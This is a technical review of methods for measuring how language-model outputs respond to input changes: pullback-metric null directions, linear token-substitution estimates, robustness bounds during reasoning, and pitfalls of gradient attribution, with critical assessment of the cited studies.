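For a network, the flat directions are the eigenvectors of the pullback metric with eigenvalue zero. A curve that follows them everywhere has length zero under the metric, because no part of it changes the output. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (Benfenati and Marta, 2022) builds the set of inputs equivalent to a given input as the union of all such null curves through it. Their companion paper, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021), shows that a step along an eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue leaves the set.

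Two inputs in the same set have exactly the same output, but inputs with the same output can also lie in separate pieces that no null curve connects. A walk that starts in one piece never reaches the others. The theory therefore doesn't settle the conjecture from the "bark" experiment that all inputs with the same output are connected.

The proofs also assume that each layer's Jacobian has full rank everywhere. In *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2025) argue that transformers meet this assumption because their components are smooth. Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee full rank, so for transformers the theory is better read as a guide to designing algorithms than as a proof that they work.

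### SiMEC and SiMExp

Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues turn the theory into two algorithms. SiMEC (Singular Metric Equivalence Class) walks within a set of equal output, and SiMExp (Singular Metric Exploration) crosses from one set to another. Both repeat the same steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian $J$ of the output probabilities at the current embeddings and form the matrix $J^TJ$.
2. Find its eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
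3. Pick an eigenvector at random. SiMEC picks among those with eigenvalue zero, and SiMExp among the rest.
4. Move along it by $\eta\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}}$, where the $\lambda$s are the smallest and largest nonzero eigenvalues and $\eta$ is a multiplier that the user chooses.
5. If the new point lies outside the range of values that the embedding layer can produce, move it back inside.

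They ran both algorithms on four small models. Two were transformer image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR10). The other two were versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that processes a whole sentence at once and fills in blanks. One classified texts as neutral, offensive or hate speech, and the other filled in missing words in WinoBias, a set of sentences about gender stereotypes. The algorithms could change every part of an image, but in the main text runs they could change only the token with the highest attribution score.

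The table gives the average number of times per 1,000 iterations that two classes swapped places in the model's ranking.

| Algorithm | Multiplier $\eta$ | MNIST | CIFAR10 | WinoBias | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiMEC | 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SiMEC | 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| SiMExp | 1 | 1.31 | 2.60 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| SiMExp | 10 | 11.91 | 18.70 | 3.25 | 3.64 |

SiMEC never changed the top class. SiMExp changed it at least once on every dataset with the larger steps, but only on CIFAR10 and the hate speech data with the smaller ones. On the hate speech data, the average probability of the original class stayed at 0.88 under SiMEC and fell to 0.44 under SiMExp.

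The algorithms do roughly what the theory predicts, but the evidence for SiMEC is weaker than it looks. Three class probabilities add up to one, so a three-class model has at most two sensitive directions. A BERT embedding usually has 768 dimensions, so only about 5% of a random step's length would lie along those two directions. Random steps would therefore also change the probabilities slowly. The paper's baseline doesn't test this, because it moves up or down the gradient with a little noise added. The upward version, meant to stay in the original class, raises that class's probability instead of holding it constant.

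An earlier version of the paper (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) included a partly random walk on the digit classifier. In the 339 seconds that SiMEC took to produce 1,000 images, the random walk produced up to 36,000. But nearly all of them were close to a single colour, and on average only 19 had enough contrast to pass the authors' filter. This comparison shows an advantage for SiMEC in the variety of its images, but it doesn't test how constant the probabilities stay.

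Speed is the main obstacle to using these methods on larger models. The time to find the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. One iteration for one token in the hate speech model took 0.31 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. For the 20-token prompt at the start of this section, the eigenvector step alone would take about 150,000 times as much computation as it does for 768 dimensions.

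However, SiMEC doesn't need the full set of eigenvectors. A direction is null if it is perpendicular to every row of $J$. For three classes, two backward passes give enough rows. Subtracting a random vector's components along those rows leaves a null direction. Benfenati and colleagues propose partial decompositions for large models.

### From embeddings back to words

A walk ends at an embedding that matches no token. To turn it back into words, Benfenati and colleagues feed the altered embeddings into a BERT model trained to fill in blanks, whose final layers score every word in the vocabulary at each position. They then put high-scoring words into the original sentence at the positions they explored. For images, they can invert the embedding layer directly because they built their image models to allow it.

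SiMEC keeps the output constant as it changes the embeddings, but the output may change once those embeddings are decoded into a sentence. In the 2024 version, the authors ran both algorithms on eight hateful sentences written by ChatGPT, decoded each altered token into its five most likely words, and classified the new sentences. Some sentences from SiMEC walks changed the classifier's prediction.

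The 2025 version reports better agreement between the probabilities for the altered embeddings and those for the decoded text or image, with a median distance of 0.0 for SiMEC and 0.049 for SiMExp. But SiMEC's decoded outputs hardly varied, with an average difference of 0.002 from one iteration to the next, compared with 0.083 for SiMExp. A median of zero would be expected if most SiMEC walks decode to the original sentence.

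The paper's one worked text example is an insult that the model classifies as offensive. After a SiMExp walk over all its tokens, the model classifies the decoded version as hate speech, but that version has a full stop in place of "mother" and "die" in place of half of another word, so it isn't a sentence anyone would write. The image example is more convincing because the altered photograph still looks like a cat but the model labels it a dog. So far, the method has followed sets of equal output through the embedding space of small classifiers, but it hasn't produced a set of readable sentences that share an output.

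### A matrix that reproduces one output

Golden's detached Jacobian may look like a shortcut to the null directions. It consists of one matrix per token, and multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding up the results gives the model's final output vector:

$$y = \sum_t J_t^+ x_t$$

A direction that these matrices shrink to almost nothing can still change the output, because $J_t^+$ is not the derivative.

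Golden's construction relies on the fact that many operations in a transformer have the form $A(x)\,x$, a factor that depends on the input times the input itself. He freezes the factor at its current value and differentiates only the rest. The activation function Swish is a simple case. It multiplies a number $x$ by a gate, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which lies between 0 and 1. Here is what happens with the gate frozen:

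| | $x = 2$ | $x = -2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output of Swish | 1.762 | −0.238 |
| Gate | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Gate times input | 1.762 | −0.238 |
| True slope | 1.091 | −0.091 |
| Actual change in output when $x$ rises by 0.1 | +0.109 | −0.009 |
| Change predicted with the gate frozen | +0.088 | +0.012 |

The frozen gate reproduces the output exactly in both columns, but it underestimates the effect of the change in the first column and gives the wrong sign in the second. The true slope predicts the changes well but doesn't reproduce the output, since $1.091 \times 2$ is 2.18.

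Golden treats the other nonlinear steps in the same way. In normalisation, he freezes the vector size that the layer divides by. Making the vector 10% longer leaves the real output unchanged, but the frozen version predicts a 10% increase. In attention, he freezes the weights that determine how much each position draws on the others. The detached Jacobian therefore omits every effect that comes from changes in these weights, and replacing a word can easily change them.

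*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in double precision, for models of up to 14 billion parameters. With less precise arithmetic, Golden finds errors of about $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$. The small error in double precision shows that the code carries out the algebra correctly. It isn't evidence that the model behaves simply, because the same identity would hold for an untrained network of the same design.

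A few singular directions account for most of the matrices' effect, and many of these resemble recognisable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions decode to candidates for the next word, such as "most" and "first". The input directions decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that have no clear connection to the prompt.

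Golden's reconstruction describes how the embeddings combine to give the current output when the gates and attention weights are held fixed. Golden notes that it is accurate only at the input for which he computed it, not at nearby inputs. Estimating the effect of a change in wording requires the ordinary Jacobian.

### How far the last hidden state can move

None of these methods says how large a change the answer can withstand. *Beyond Confidence* estimates this for the last hidden state $y$ with the Token Constraint Bound, which it derives from the Frobenius norm $\|J_p\|_F$ of the probabilities' Jacobian. To first order, a change $\Delta y$ moves the vector of probabilities by at most $\|J_p\|_F\|\Delta y\|$. Keeping that movement below a tolerance $\epsilon$ gives the bound

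$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{\|J_p\|_F}, \qquad \|J_p\|_F^2 = \sum_i p_i^2\,\|w_i - \mu\|^2$$

where $w_i$ is the row of $W$ for token $i$ and $\mu = \sum_j p_j w_j$ is the average row, weighted by probability. The second formula follows because row $i$ of $J_p$ is $p_i(w_i - \mu)$.

The paper presents $\delta$ as a safety margin for the top token, but the bound limits the change in the probabilities and not the distance to a different answer. Two possible answers are enough to show the difference. Let $d$ be the distance between their rows of $W$. The logit gap is linear in $y$, so the shortest move that brings the two answers level has length $s/d$ exactly. With the paper's tolerance of $\epsilon = 1$, the bound comes to $1/(\sqrt2\,p_Ap_B\,d)$:

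| Logit gap $s$ | Probability of A | Distance to a tie, times $d$ | Token Constraint Bound, times $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 6 | 287 |

When the gap is zero, the smallest change can alter the answer, but the bound is well above zero. At a gap of 6, the bound is almost 50 times the true distance because softmax is nearly flat there. Since $\delta$ is used only to compare prompts, its scale matters less than it would for a guarantee. For a full vocabulary, the exact distance is the smallest value of $(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)/\|w_{\text{top}} - w_j\|$ over all rivals $j$, which takes hardly any more computation.

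The comparisons between prompts also have a problem, because a high $\delta$ on 309 varied prompts for Llama 3.1 8B mostly meant that the model had spread its probability over many tokens, and the top token is often easy to displace in that case. On these prompts, $\delta$ correlated at 0.95 with the effective number of tokens among which the model was undecided, and at −0.40 with the gap between the top two logits. It rose with the gap only on 360 prompts chosen for high confidence, where the correlation was 0.62.

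The authors also used $\delta$ to revise prompts. On ambiguous multiple-choice exam questions, the revised prompts raised accuracy from 0.40 to 0.70 and worst-case accuracy under small perturbations from 0.15 to 0.30. The authors chose these prompts for accuracy as well as for $\delta$, so it is hard to say how much the bound contributed. A separate comparison, with prompts chosen by the probability of the correct answer, is more favourable to the bound. Prompts chosen using $\delta$ had about the same average accuracy (0.72 against 0.70) but higher worst-case accuracy (0.65 against 0.40).

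A stable answer is also not necessarily correct. Adding the clarification "7 days" to one arithmetic word problem lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% and raised $\delta$ from 8.2 to 47. Also removing the worked examples and adding an instruction to break the problem down algebraically left accuracy at 0% and raised $\delta$ to 49,450.

### Insensitivity to changes that matter

A null direction can be good or bad. An applicant would want a loan decision to be insensitive to their first name, but not to the word "unemployed". The Jacobian doesn't show which changes ought to matter, so a model that wrongly ignores part of its input can be mistaken for a robust one.

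In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues looked for this fault with a procedure called input reduction. They scored each word by gradient times input, deleted the lowest-scoring word, rescored the rest, and repeated this as long as the prediction stayed the same. They found even shorter inputs by trying several low-scoring words at each step.

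Feng and colleagues tested recurrent networks from before the spread of transformers. One answered questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), one judged whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and one answered questions about a picture (VQA). They shortened only the question, or only the second sentence for SNLI. The shortened text averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. In one case, they cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model still gave the same correct answer, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91.

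Unlike the models, people did much worse with the shortened questions, and their scores fell from 81 to 32 on SQuAD and from 76 to 41 on VQA. When asked to choose between a shortened input and one cut to the same length at random, people had no consistent preference on most of the tasks.

The deletions also show that flat directions change as words are removed. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, deleting one unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. The prediction barely changes, but the gradient that ranks the words changes a lot, just as the flat direction turns with movement around the circle.

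The researchers blame overconfidence, since the models had never seen nonsense in training and so had not learned to be unsure about it. To test this, they trained the models further to spread their predictions evenly on the shortened inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, but on SQuAD the average shortened question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and the human score on these questions rose from 32 to 52. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have these benefits.

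Overconfidence may be only part of the explanation. The SQuAD model still had the paragraph and had to choose an answer from it, so repeating the most obvious one was a reasonable guess. Shortcuts in the data may also contribute. A model of a different design, given 150 shortened SNLI inputs, made the same prediction 81% of the time, which suggests that both models had learned similar associations between single words and labels.

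A year later, *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) used input reduction to explain the errors of BERT-based sentiment classifiers, not to look for insensitivity. It treated the words that remained just before the prediction flipped as the most important. This assumes that the model's confidence is meaningful for sentences with missing words, which Feng and colleagues' results give reason to doubt.

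## Does the linear estimate hold when whole words change?

Replacing a word swaps one row of the embedding table for another, but the gradient gives the slope only at the original row. In the small open-weight models that researchers have tested, an estimate based on that slope finds influential replacements in the whole vocabulary better than chance does, but it ranks the most promising ones poorly.

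### The substitution estimate

Let $g$ be the gradient of the answer score $s$ with respect to one token's embedding. If we replace that embedding, $e_{\text{old}}$, with another token's, $e_{\text{new}}$, the linear estimate of the effect is

$$s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}} \approx g \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

*HotFlip* (2017) introduced this estimate to find single-character changes that make a text classifier give the wrong label. It differentiated with respect to one-hot vectors, which are all zeros except for a 1 marking the character in use. In a language model, multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table picks out one token's row. By the chain rule, the derivative for vocabulary entry $w$ is $e_w \cdot g$. The difference between two such derivatives is the estimate above, so the one-hot and embedding versions give the same number.

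The linear estimate is fast to compute. One backward pass gives $g$ at every position, and one multiplication by the embedding table turns these gradients into estimates for every possible replacement. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, this covers all two million single-token substitutions.

### Where the error comes from

Write $\delta = e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}$. The exact change in the score is

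$$s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}} = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla s(e_{\text{old}} + \alpha\delta)\, d\alpha$$

which is $\delta$ times the average slope along the straight line between the two embeddings. The linear estimate uses the slope at the start of the line in place of the average. The leading part of the error is $\tfrac12 \delta^T H \delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It grows with the square of the distance, and we can't make the distance smaller because the vocabulary fixes it.

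Suppose that an embedding is a single number $a$, the score is $2a - a^2$, and the current token sits at 0, where the slope is 2. Three other tokens are available:

| Replacement | Position | Linear estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.75 |
| Q | 1.5 | +3.0 | +0.75 |
| R | 3.0 | +6.0 | −3.0 |

The estimate ranks R first, even though R is the only replacement that lowers the score. Errors this severe are rare in real models, but the bias is general. For a given direction, the estimate grows in proportion to distance, so distant tokens tend to fill both ends of the ranking, even though the slope at the starting point is least informative about them.

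When an edit changes two words, the linear estimate has a further source of error. It is the sum of the separate estimates for each change, so it leaves out any interaction between the words. Take a sentiment classifier that labels "not bad" as positive. Changing "not" to "very" makes the phrase negative, and so does changing "bad" to "good". Making both changes gives "very good", which is positive. Even if an additive estimate got both single changes right, it would predict that making both changes gives a very negative phrase.

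The linear estimate holds well for small enough nudges to a token's embedding. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tested this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. In the middle layers, the resulting change grew as the size of the nudge raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where exact proportionality would give a power of 1. The relation broke down for the very smallest nudges because rounding errors in half-precision arithmetic swamped them. A nudge used to check a gradient can therefore be too small as well as too large. The experiment did not include nudges as large as the distance between two words' embeddings.

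### How well the estimate ranks real substitutions

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) provides the most direct test of the ranking. It looks for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a hidden state into many components, most of them zero at any one time. A feature might respond to words such as "bit" and "little", or to any text about Marvel films. The standard gradient-guided search picks a position in the prompt, draws replacements at random from the tokens with the best linear estimates, runs the model on each and keeps the best one.

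A test of the estimates' accuracy retraced the most and least successful searches for each of 50 features. Two sets of 64 candidates were generated along the way, one drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and the other sampled from the model's own predictions for that position. If the estimates were accurate, most of the replacements that raised the activation would have come from the top of the ranking.

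In the gradient-picked set, the replacements that helped were spread almost evenly over all 1,024 ranks, so a token near the top was hardly more likely to help than one near rank 1,000. The top ranks did account for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The estimate therefore occasionally identifies an exceptionally good replacement, but it is a poor predictor of whether a given replacement will help at all.

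The estimate is still informative despite the even spread. When tokens were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ones produced more improvements. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the top 1,024 are the best-ranked 0.4%, and a ranking can be informative overall without separating the candidates within such a small fraction.

The candidates sampled from the model's predictions revealed a more specific fault in the estimate. Many of those that helped were near the top of the gradient ranking, but a second cluster of helpful candidates, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, was at the very bottom. If this also happens with answer scores, someone using the ranking to check whether a loan decision depends on the form's layout could easily miss that it does.

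Gradient guidance improved the search as a whole only modestly. Gradient-guided search reached a higher activation on 56.4% of 486 features than a gradient-free method that built prompts from the model's own likely continuations. ADAPT starts from such continuations, then alternates at random between gradient-picked and model-sampled replacements. It did better than gradient-guided search on 70.4% of the features.

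These features are probably harder to predict than a logit gap. Some respond to only one token, and such a narrow response is hard to detect from the slope. The prompts were also mostly gibberish. The results are a reason to distrust small differences in a gradient ranking, but we can't infer from them how large the error is for an ordinary question with two possible answers.

### Staying close to the original token

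If distance causes the error, one remedy is to consider only nearby tokens. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, do this in a search for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model fails to repeat when asked to. They look for tokens that make the model uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token prediction $H(t)$, and estimate the entropy for a new token with the same formula:

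$$H(t) \approx H(t_0) + \nabla H(t_0) \cdot (e_t - e_{t_0})$$

The search starts from a token $t_0$ and estimates the entropy of each of the 32 nearest tokens in embedding space. It then runs the model on the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest true entropy.

The tests covered ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral families. On average, the method found 612 glitch tokens among the first 1,000 tokens it checked, compared with 554 for the best earlier method, which uses no gradients and looks for unusual embeddings. Detection fell markedly when the search covered the whole vocabulary, and it generally declined as the neighbourhood grew. Running the model on one candidate per round instead of eight made little difference.

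Wu and colleagues conclude that the linear estimate is more accurate at short range. That is very likely true, but the number of glitch tokens found is only indirect evidence for it. Glitch tokens tend to cluster in embedding space, so a search that stays close to its last find should do well even with a mediocre estimate. Wu and colleagues did not test random choice among the same 32 neighbours, a comparison that would separate the two explanations.

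The restriction to the 32 nearest tokens is also less useful outside a search. An applicant who wants to know whether a different first name would have changed the decision has a particular name in mind, and it may not be among those 32. A closer token can't be substituted for that name without changing the question, so a better estimate requires a different method.

### More accurate estimates and their costs

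Averaging the slope over points along the line between the two embeddings shrinks the error toward zero as the number of points grows. This is integrated gradients with the replacement word as one end of the path. In the toy example, the average slope between 0 and 3 is −1, which gives the correct change of −3 for R. But each point takes a forward and a backward pass. If one wants only the total effect, a single forward pass with the new word in place gives the exact change with less computation. Averaging is useful when several words change at once and one wants to divide the total change among them.

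Another option is to add the second-order term, $\tfrac12\delta^TH\delta$. Automatic differentiation can multiply the Hessian by a vector without writing out the Hessian, using perhaps as much compute as two gradients. For a model with 2,048-dimensional embeddings, 2,048 such products give the whole block of $H$ for one token, and evaluating every candidate replacement after that takes little time. The second-order estimate would be exact for the toy score, which is quadratic. In a network, the curvature also changes between the original embedding and its replacement, so the extra term can make the estimate worse when the two are far apart.

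Suppose that we want to compare all 100,000 replacements for one token. The times below use the speeds that Liu and colleagues measured on one graphics card, 0.069 seconds for a forward pass and 0.027 for a backward pass, and assume that the passes run one at a time:

| Method | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate for all | 0.1 seconds | first order |
| Second-order estimate for all | about 7 minutes | second order |
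| Average over 20 points on each path | about 53 hours | close to exact |
| Forward pass for each | about 1.9 hours | exact |
| Linear estimate, then a forward pass for the best 1,024 | about 71 seconds | exact for those 1,024 |
| Forward pass for the 32 nearest tokens | about 2 seconds | exact for those 32 |

Running many prompts together would shorten most of these times without changing the overall comparison. The best balance of accuracy and time comes from making a shortlist with the linear estimate and checking it with forward passes. This gives the true effect of every candidate checked, but it can still miss strong replacements that the gradient ranked low. Adding candidates from another source, as Cardoso and colleagues do with the model's own predictions, reduces this risk and takes no longer per candidate.

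When the output of interest is the whole prediction, the pullback metric estimates the KL divergence to second order as $\tfrac12\delta^TJ^TFJ\delta$, using only first derivatives. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested this estimate on hidden states in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral). They added vectors in 64 random directions, at 14 lengths from 0.3 to 128, and the predicted divergence closely tracked the measured one.

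That is encouraging, but random directions are an easy case, because most of their length lies along directions that hardly affect the output. Training shapes the embedding table, so the difference between two words' embeddings is not random. The test also started from hidden states partway through the network, so the formula had fewer layers to approximate than it would from the input embeddings.

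### Answers longer than one token

The analysis so far covers one forward pass. A longer answer takes one pass per token, and the chain of derivatives breaks each time the model picks a token. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, so a small enough change in the input doesn't change the choice, and the derivative of the choice is zero. Where two tokens tie, the choice jumps from one to the other and has no derivative. Random sampling has the same problem once the random numbers are fixed.

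The usual solution is to let the model write its answer once and then hold that text fixed. If the prompt is $x$ and the answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the log probability of the whole answer is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

With the tokens held fixed, every term is a smooth function of the prompt's embeddings, and one backward pass gives the gradient of the sum. Shafran and Geva use the same idea to follow the effect of a change in a hidden state. They compute a separate Jacobian for the logits at each later position and add up the first-order effects. In most cases, the effects had levelled off by about nine positions, so Shafran and Geva stopped there.

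The linear estimate can work well under these conditions. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tests it on written solutions to eight school mathematics problems by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The test holds the reasoning fixed, shrinks one reasoning token's hidden state by a fraction $\varepsilon$ at one layer, and measures how far the log probability of the final answer falls. For the quarter of token and layer combinations with the largest effects, the median fall was within about 10% of the linear estimate, though a median can hide large individual errors. Shrinking a vector is also a gentle change, because the normalisation step at the start of the next block cancels it, so it acts only through the copy of the vector that bypasses the block.

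Holding the text fixed also removes one of the main effects a prompt has on a long answer, which is to change what the model writes along the way. Suppose a model first writes one word of reasoning, U or V, and then answers A with probability 0.9 after U and 0.2 after V. An edit to the prompt lowers the probability of U from 0.55 to 0.45 and changes nothing else.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
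|---|---|---|
| Probability of A with the reasoning held at U | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of A when the model samples its reasoning | 0.585 | 0.515 |
| Probability of A under greedy decoding | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The gradient of the answer with the text held fixed is zero, even though the edit has a large effect. Including the reasoning word in the score would show that U had become less likely, but not that V leads to a different answer.

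The middle row suggests a way round the problem. Although each sampled text is a discrete choice, its probability varies smoothly with the prompt, and so does the average result over all possible texts. If $f(y)$ is 1 when text $y$ ends in answer A and 0 otherwise, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(y)\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

One can estimate the right-hand side by sampling many complete texts, computing the fixed-text gradient for each, and averaging over all the samples, counting those that don't end in A as zero. The estimate includes the effect of changes in the reasoning, but it may need a great many samples because the gradients of long texts vary widely between them.

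### Do small changes grow or shrink during reasoning?

Two recent papers seem to disagree about what happens when the generated text can change. Jaca and colleagues added random perturbations to the embeddings of a prompt, with a total length between 0.00025 and 0.0005, and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generate its reasoning with greedy decoding. At first, the original and perturbed runs produced identical text and differed only in their hidden states, and this difference sometimes shrank. Eventually, the two runs chose different tokens at a point where two options were nearly tied. Each run then continued from different text, and their hidden states moved apart quickly until the distance stopped growing. About 90% of pairs followed this pattern.

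The paper describes this as a sign of chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Its measurements support a weaker, simpler description, in which small differences persist until they change the outcome of a close decision. The distance grew in jumps, an exponential curve usually fitted it poorly, and the measurements did not yield a reliable overall growth rate.

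Another of their experiments shows that a small change can have a late effect only if the model keeps attending to the altered prompt. They limited each token's attention to the most recent $w$ tokens and perturbed the prompt by 0.0001. With very short windows of more than one token, the runs diverged almost immediately. With medium windows, they never diverged, because identical new text filled the window and pushed out the perturbed prompt. With long windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs eventually diverged.

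Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, reach the apparently opposite conclusion that longer reasoning damps the effect of a changed input, though it never removes it completely. They treat reasoning as a series of steps in which a new hidden state depends on the previous one and on the prompt. They assume that a change in the previous state carries over by a factor of at most $\gamma$ and that a change $\delta$ in the prompt adds at most $C\|\delta\|$ at every step. After $K$ steps, the change in the hidden state is then at most

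$$\left(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\big(1-\gamma^K\big)\right)\|\delta\|$$

where $A\|\delta\|$ is the largest possible change after the first step. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the first term dies away and the limit for endless reasoning is $C\|\delta\|/(1-\gamma)$.

However, the formula doesn't support the claim about damping. The bound falls as $K$ grows only if $A$ is greater than $C/(1-\gamma)$. In the paper's setup, the first step starts from the same blank state whatever the prompt, so $A$ can't be greater than $C$, and the bound rises with every step. With $A = C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, it goes from 1.5 after one step to 1.75 after two and approaches 2. A limit above zero also doesn't prove that some effect always remains, because an upper bound only restricts how large the effect can be.

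Wang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. They gave each question to a model under 11 to 29 differently worded instructions and measured how much the final answers varied, from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different). They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Qwen3 8B. The questions came from three difficult benchmarks: one of competition mathematics, one of graduate-level science, and one covering 14 academic fields, including law and history. As they increased the number of reasoning steps they asked for from 1 to 16, the variation fell and then levelled off.

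On the mathematics questions, the variation was 0.37 for the ordinary Llama 3.1 and 0.16 for the version trained to reason at length. Some of this difference comes from accuracy, which rose from 46% to 65%, because a model that is usually right gives the same answer under most instructions. The result therefore can't show that the extra reasoning steps themselves made the model less sensitive to wording.

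The measurements in the two papers are compatible, because Jaca and colleagues compared whole texts and Wang and colleagues compared final answers. Two solutions to an algebra problem can differ from the third word on and still both give the answer 12. The theorem's assumptions do conflict with the results, because a perturbation of 0.0005 drove the hidden states far apart, which could not happen if $\gamma$ were below 1 and $C$ moderate. Greedy decoding breaks the assumption of bounded growth whenever two tokens are nearly tied, because an arbitrarily small change in the input can then switch the next token. Wang and colleagues report values of $\gamma$ below 1 for all their models, but they obtained them by fitting the formula to data as if the bound were an equality, so the values don't establish the worst-case limit that the theorem needs.

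To find out whether an edit changes the conclusion of a long answer, one has to regenerate the answer with the edit and compare the conclusions. Different wording is only weak evidence that the edit mattered, since a perturbation far smaller than any word change can also alter the wording.

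## Does a large gradient mean that the model relies on that word?

A large gradient at a word means that a small change to the word's embedding would change the answer score. The model relies on the word if removing or replacing it would change the answer. The two often go together, but removing or replacing a word with a large gradient may leave the answer unchanged, and the answer can depend entirely on a word whose gradient is close to zero. Some of these mismatches come from differentiating the wrong output and are easy to avoid, but others occur whichever output one differentiates.

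### Adding the same amount to every logit

Adding any function $g(x)$ to every logit changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g$, but softmax cancels the addition, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that a single logit can therefore have almost any gradient without any difference in the model's behaviour.

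In the toy model, let $a$ and $b$ be the steps along the first and second coordinates, and add $-3a + 9b$ to both logits:

| Quantity | Gradient before | Gradient after |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | (3, 1) | (0, 10) |
| Logit of B | (1, 1) | (−2, 10) |
| Logit gap | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Log probability of A | (0.54, 0) | (0.54, 0) |

Judging by the logit of A alone, the altered model depends only on the second coordinate, which has no effect on its answer.

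In a language model, one could make such a change by adding the same vector $c$ to every row of $W$, which raises every logit by $c \cdot y$. This would change Semantic Scope's scores, because it differentiates a single logit, but not Fisher Scope's, because the Fisher matrix of the hidden state depends only on the differences between rows. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps based on pre-softmax scores tended to highlight the upper left corner regardless of the image, while those based on probabilities did not change.

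Nobody alters an ordinary model in this way, and the raw-logit gradients of ordinary classifiers often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also reflects how typical an input looks for its class. In their experiments on image classifiers, training that strengthened this connection made the gradients more informative, and training that weakened it made them less informative. If they are right, the gradient of a raw logit partly describes what typical inputs look like rather than how the model chooses between answers.

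Differentiating the logit gap, the log probability or the whole distribution avoids the problem with no extra computation. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly advise that tests that remove parts of the input should measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit.

### The unit of length

The most sensitive direction is the one with the largest output change per unit of input change, so it depends on the unit. Suppose that the toy model stores its second coordinate in units five times as large, and that the next operation multiplies it by five to compensate. The model computes the same function, but the second column of its Jacobian is now five times larger:

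$$J' = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 5 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top singular direction was $(0.92, 0.38)$ and is now $(0.38, 0.92)$, so the second coordinate has replaced the first as the main component. The gradient of the gap is still $(2, 0)$.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, sets out the general rule for hidden states. Replace every hidden state $h$ with $Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and let the next layer undo the change. The model behaves as before. A change $\delta$ becomes $A\delta$, a gradient $g$ becomes $A^{-T}g$, and the pullback metric $G$ becomes $A^{-T}GA^{-1}$. The matrices cancel in two useful places:

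$$(A^{-T}g)\cdot(A\delta) = g\cdot\delta, \qquad (A\delta)^T(A^{-T}GA^{-1})(A\delta) = \delta^TG\delta$$

The estimated effect of a specified change is therefore the same in all coordinates, and a null direction remains null. The same algebra applies to embeddings, so the estimated effect of replacing one first name with another doesn't depend on the coordinates the model uses to store them. However, gradient norms, singular values and angles do depend on the coordinates. Rotating or evenly rescaling the coordinates preserves their rankings, but stretching them unevenly can change how both directions and tokens rank.

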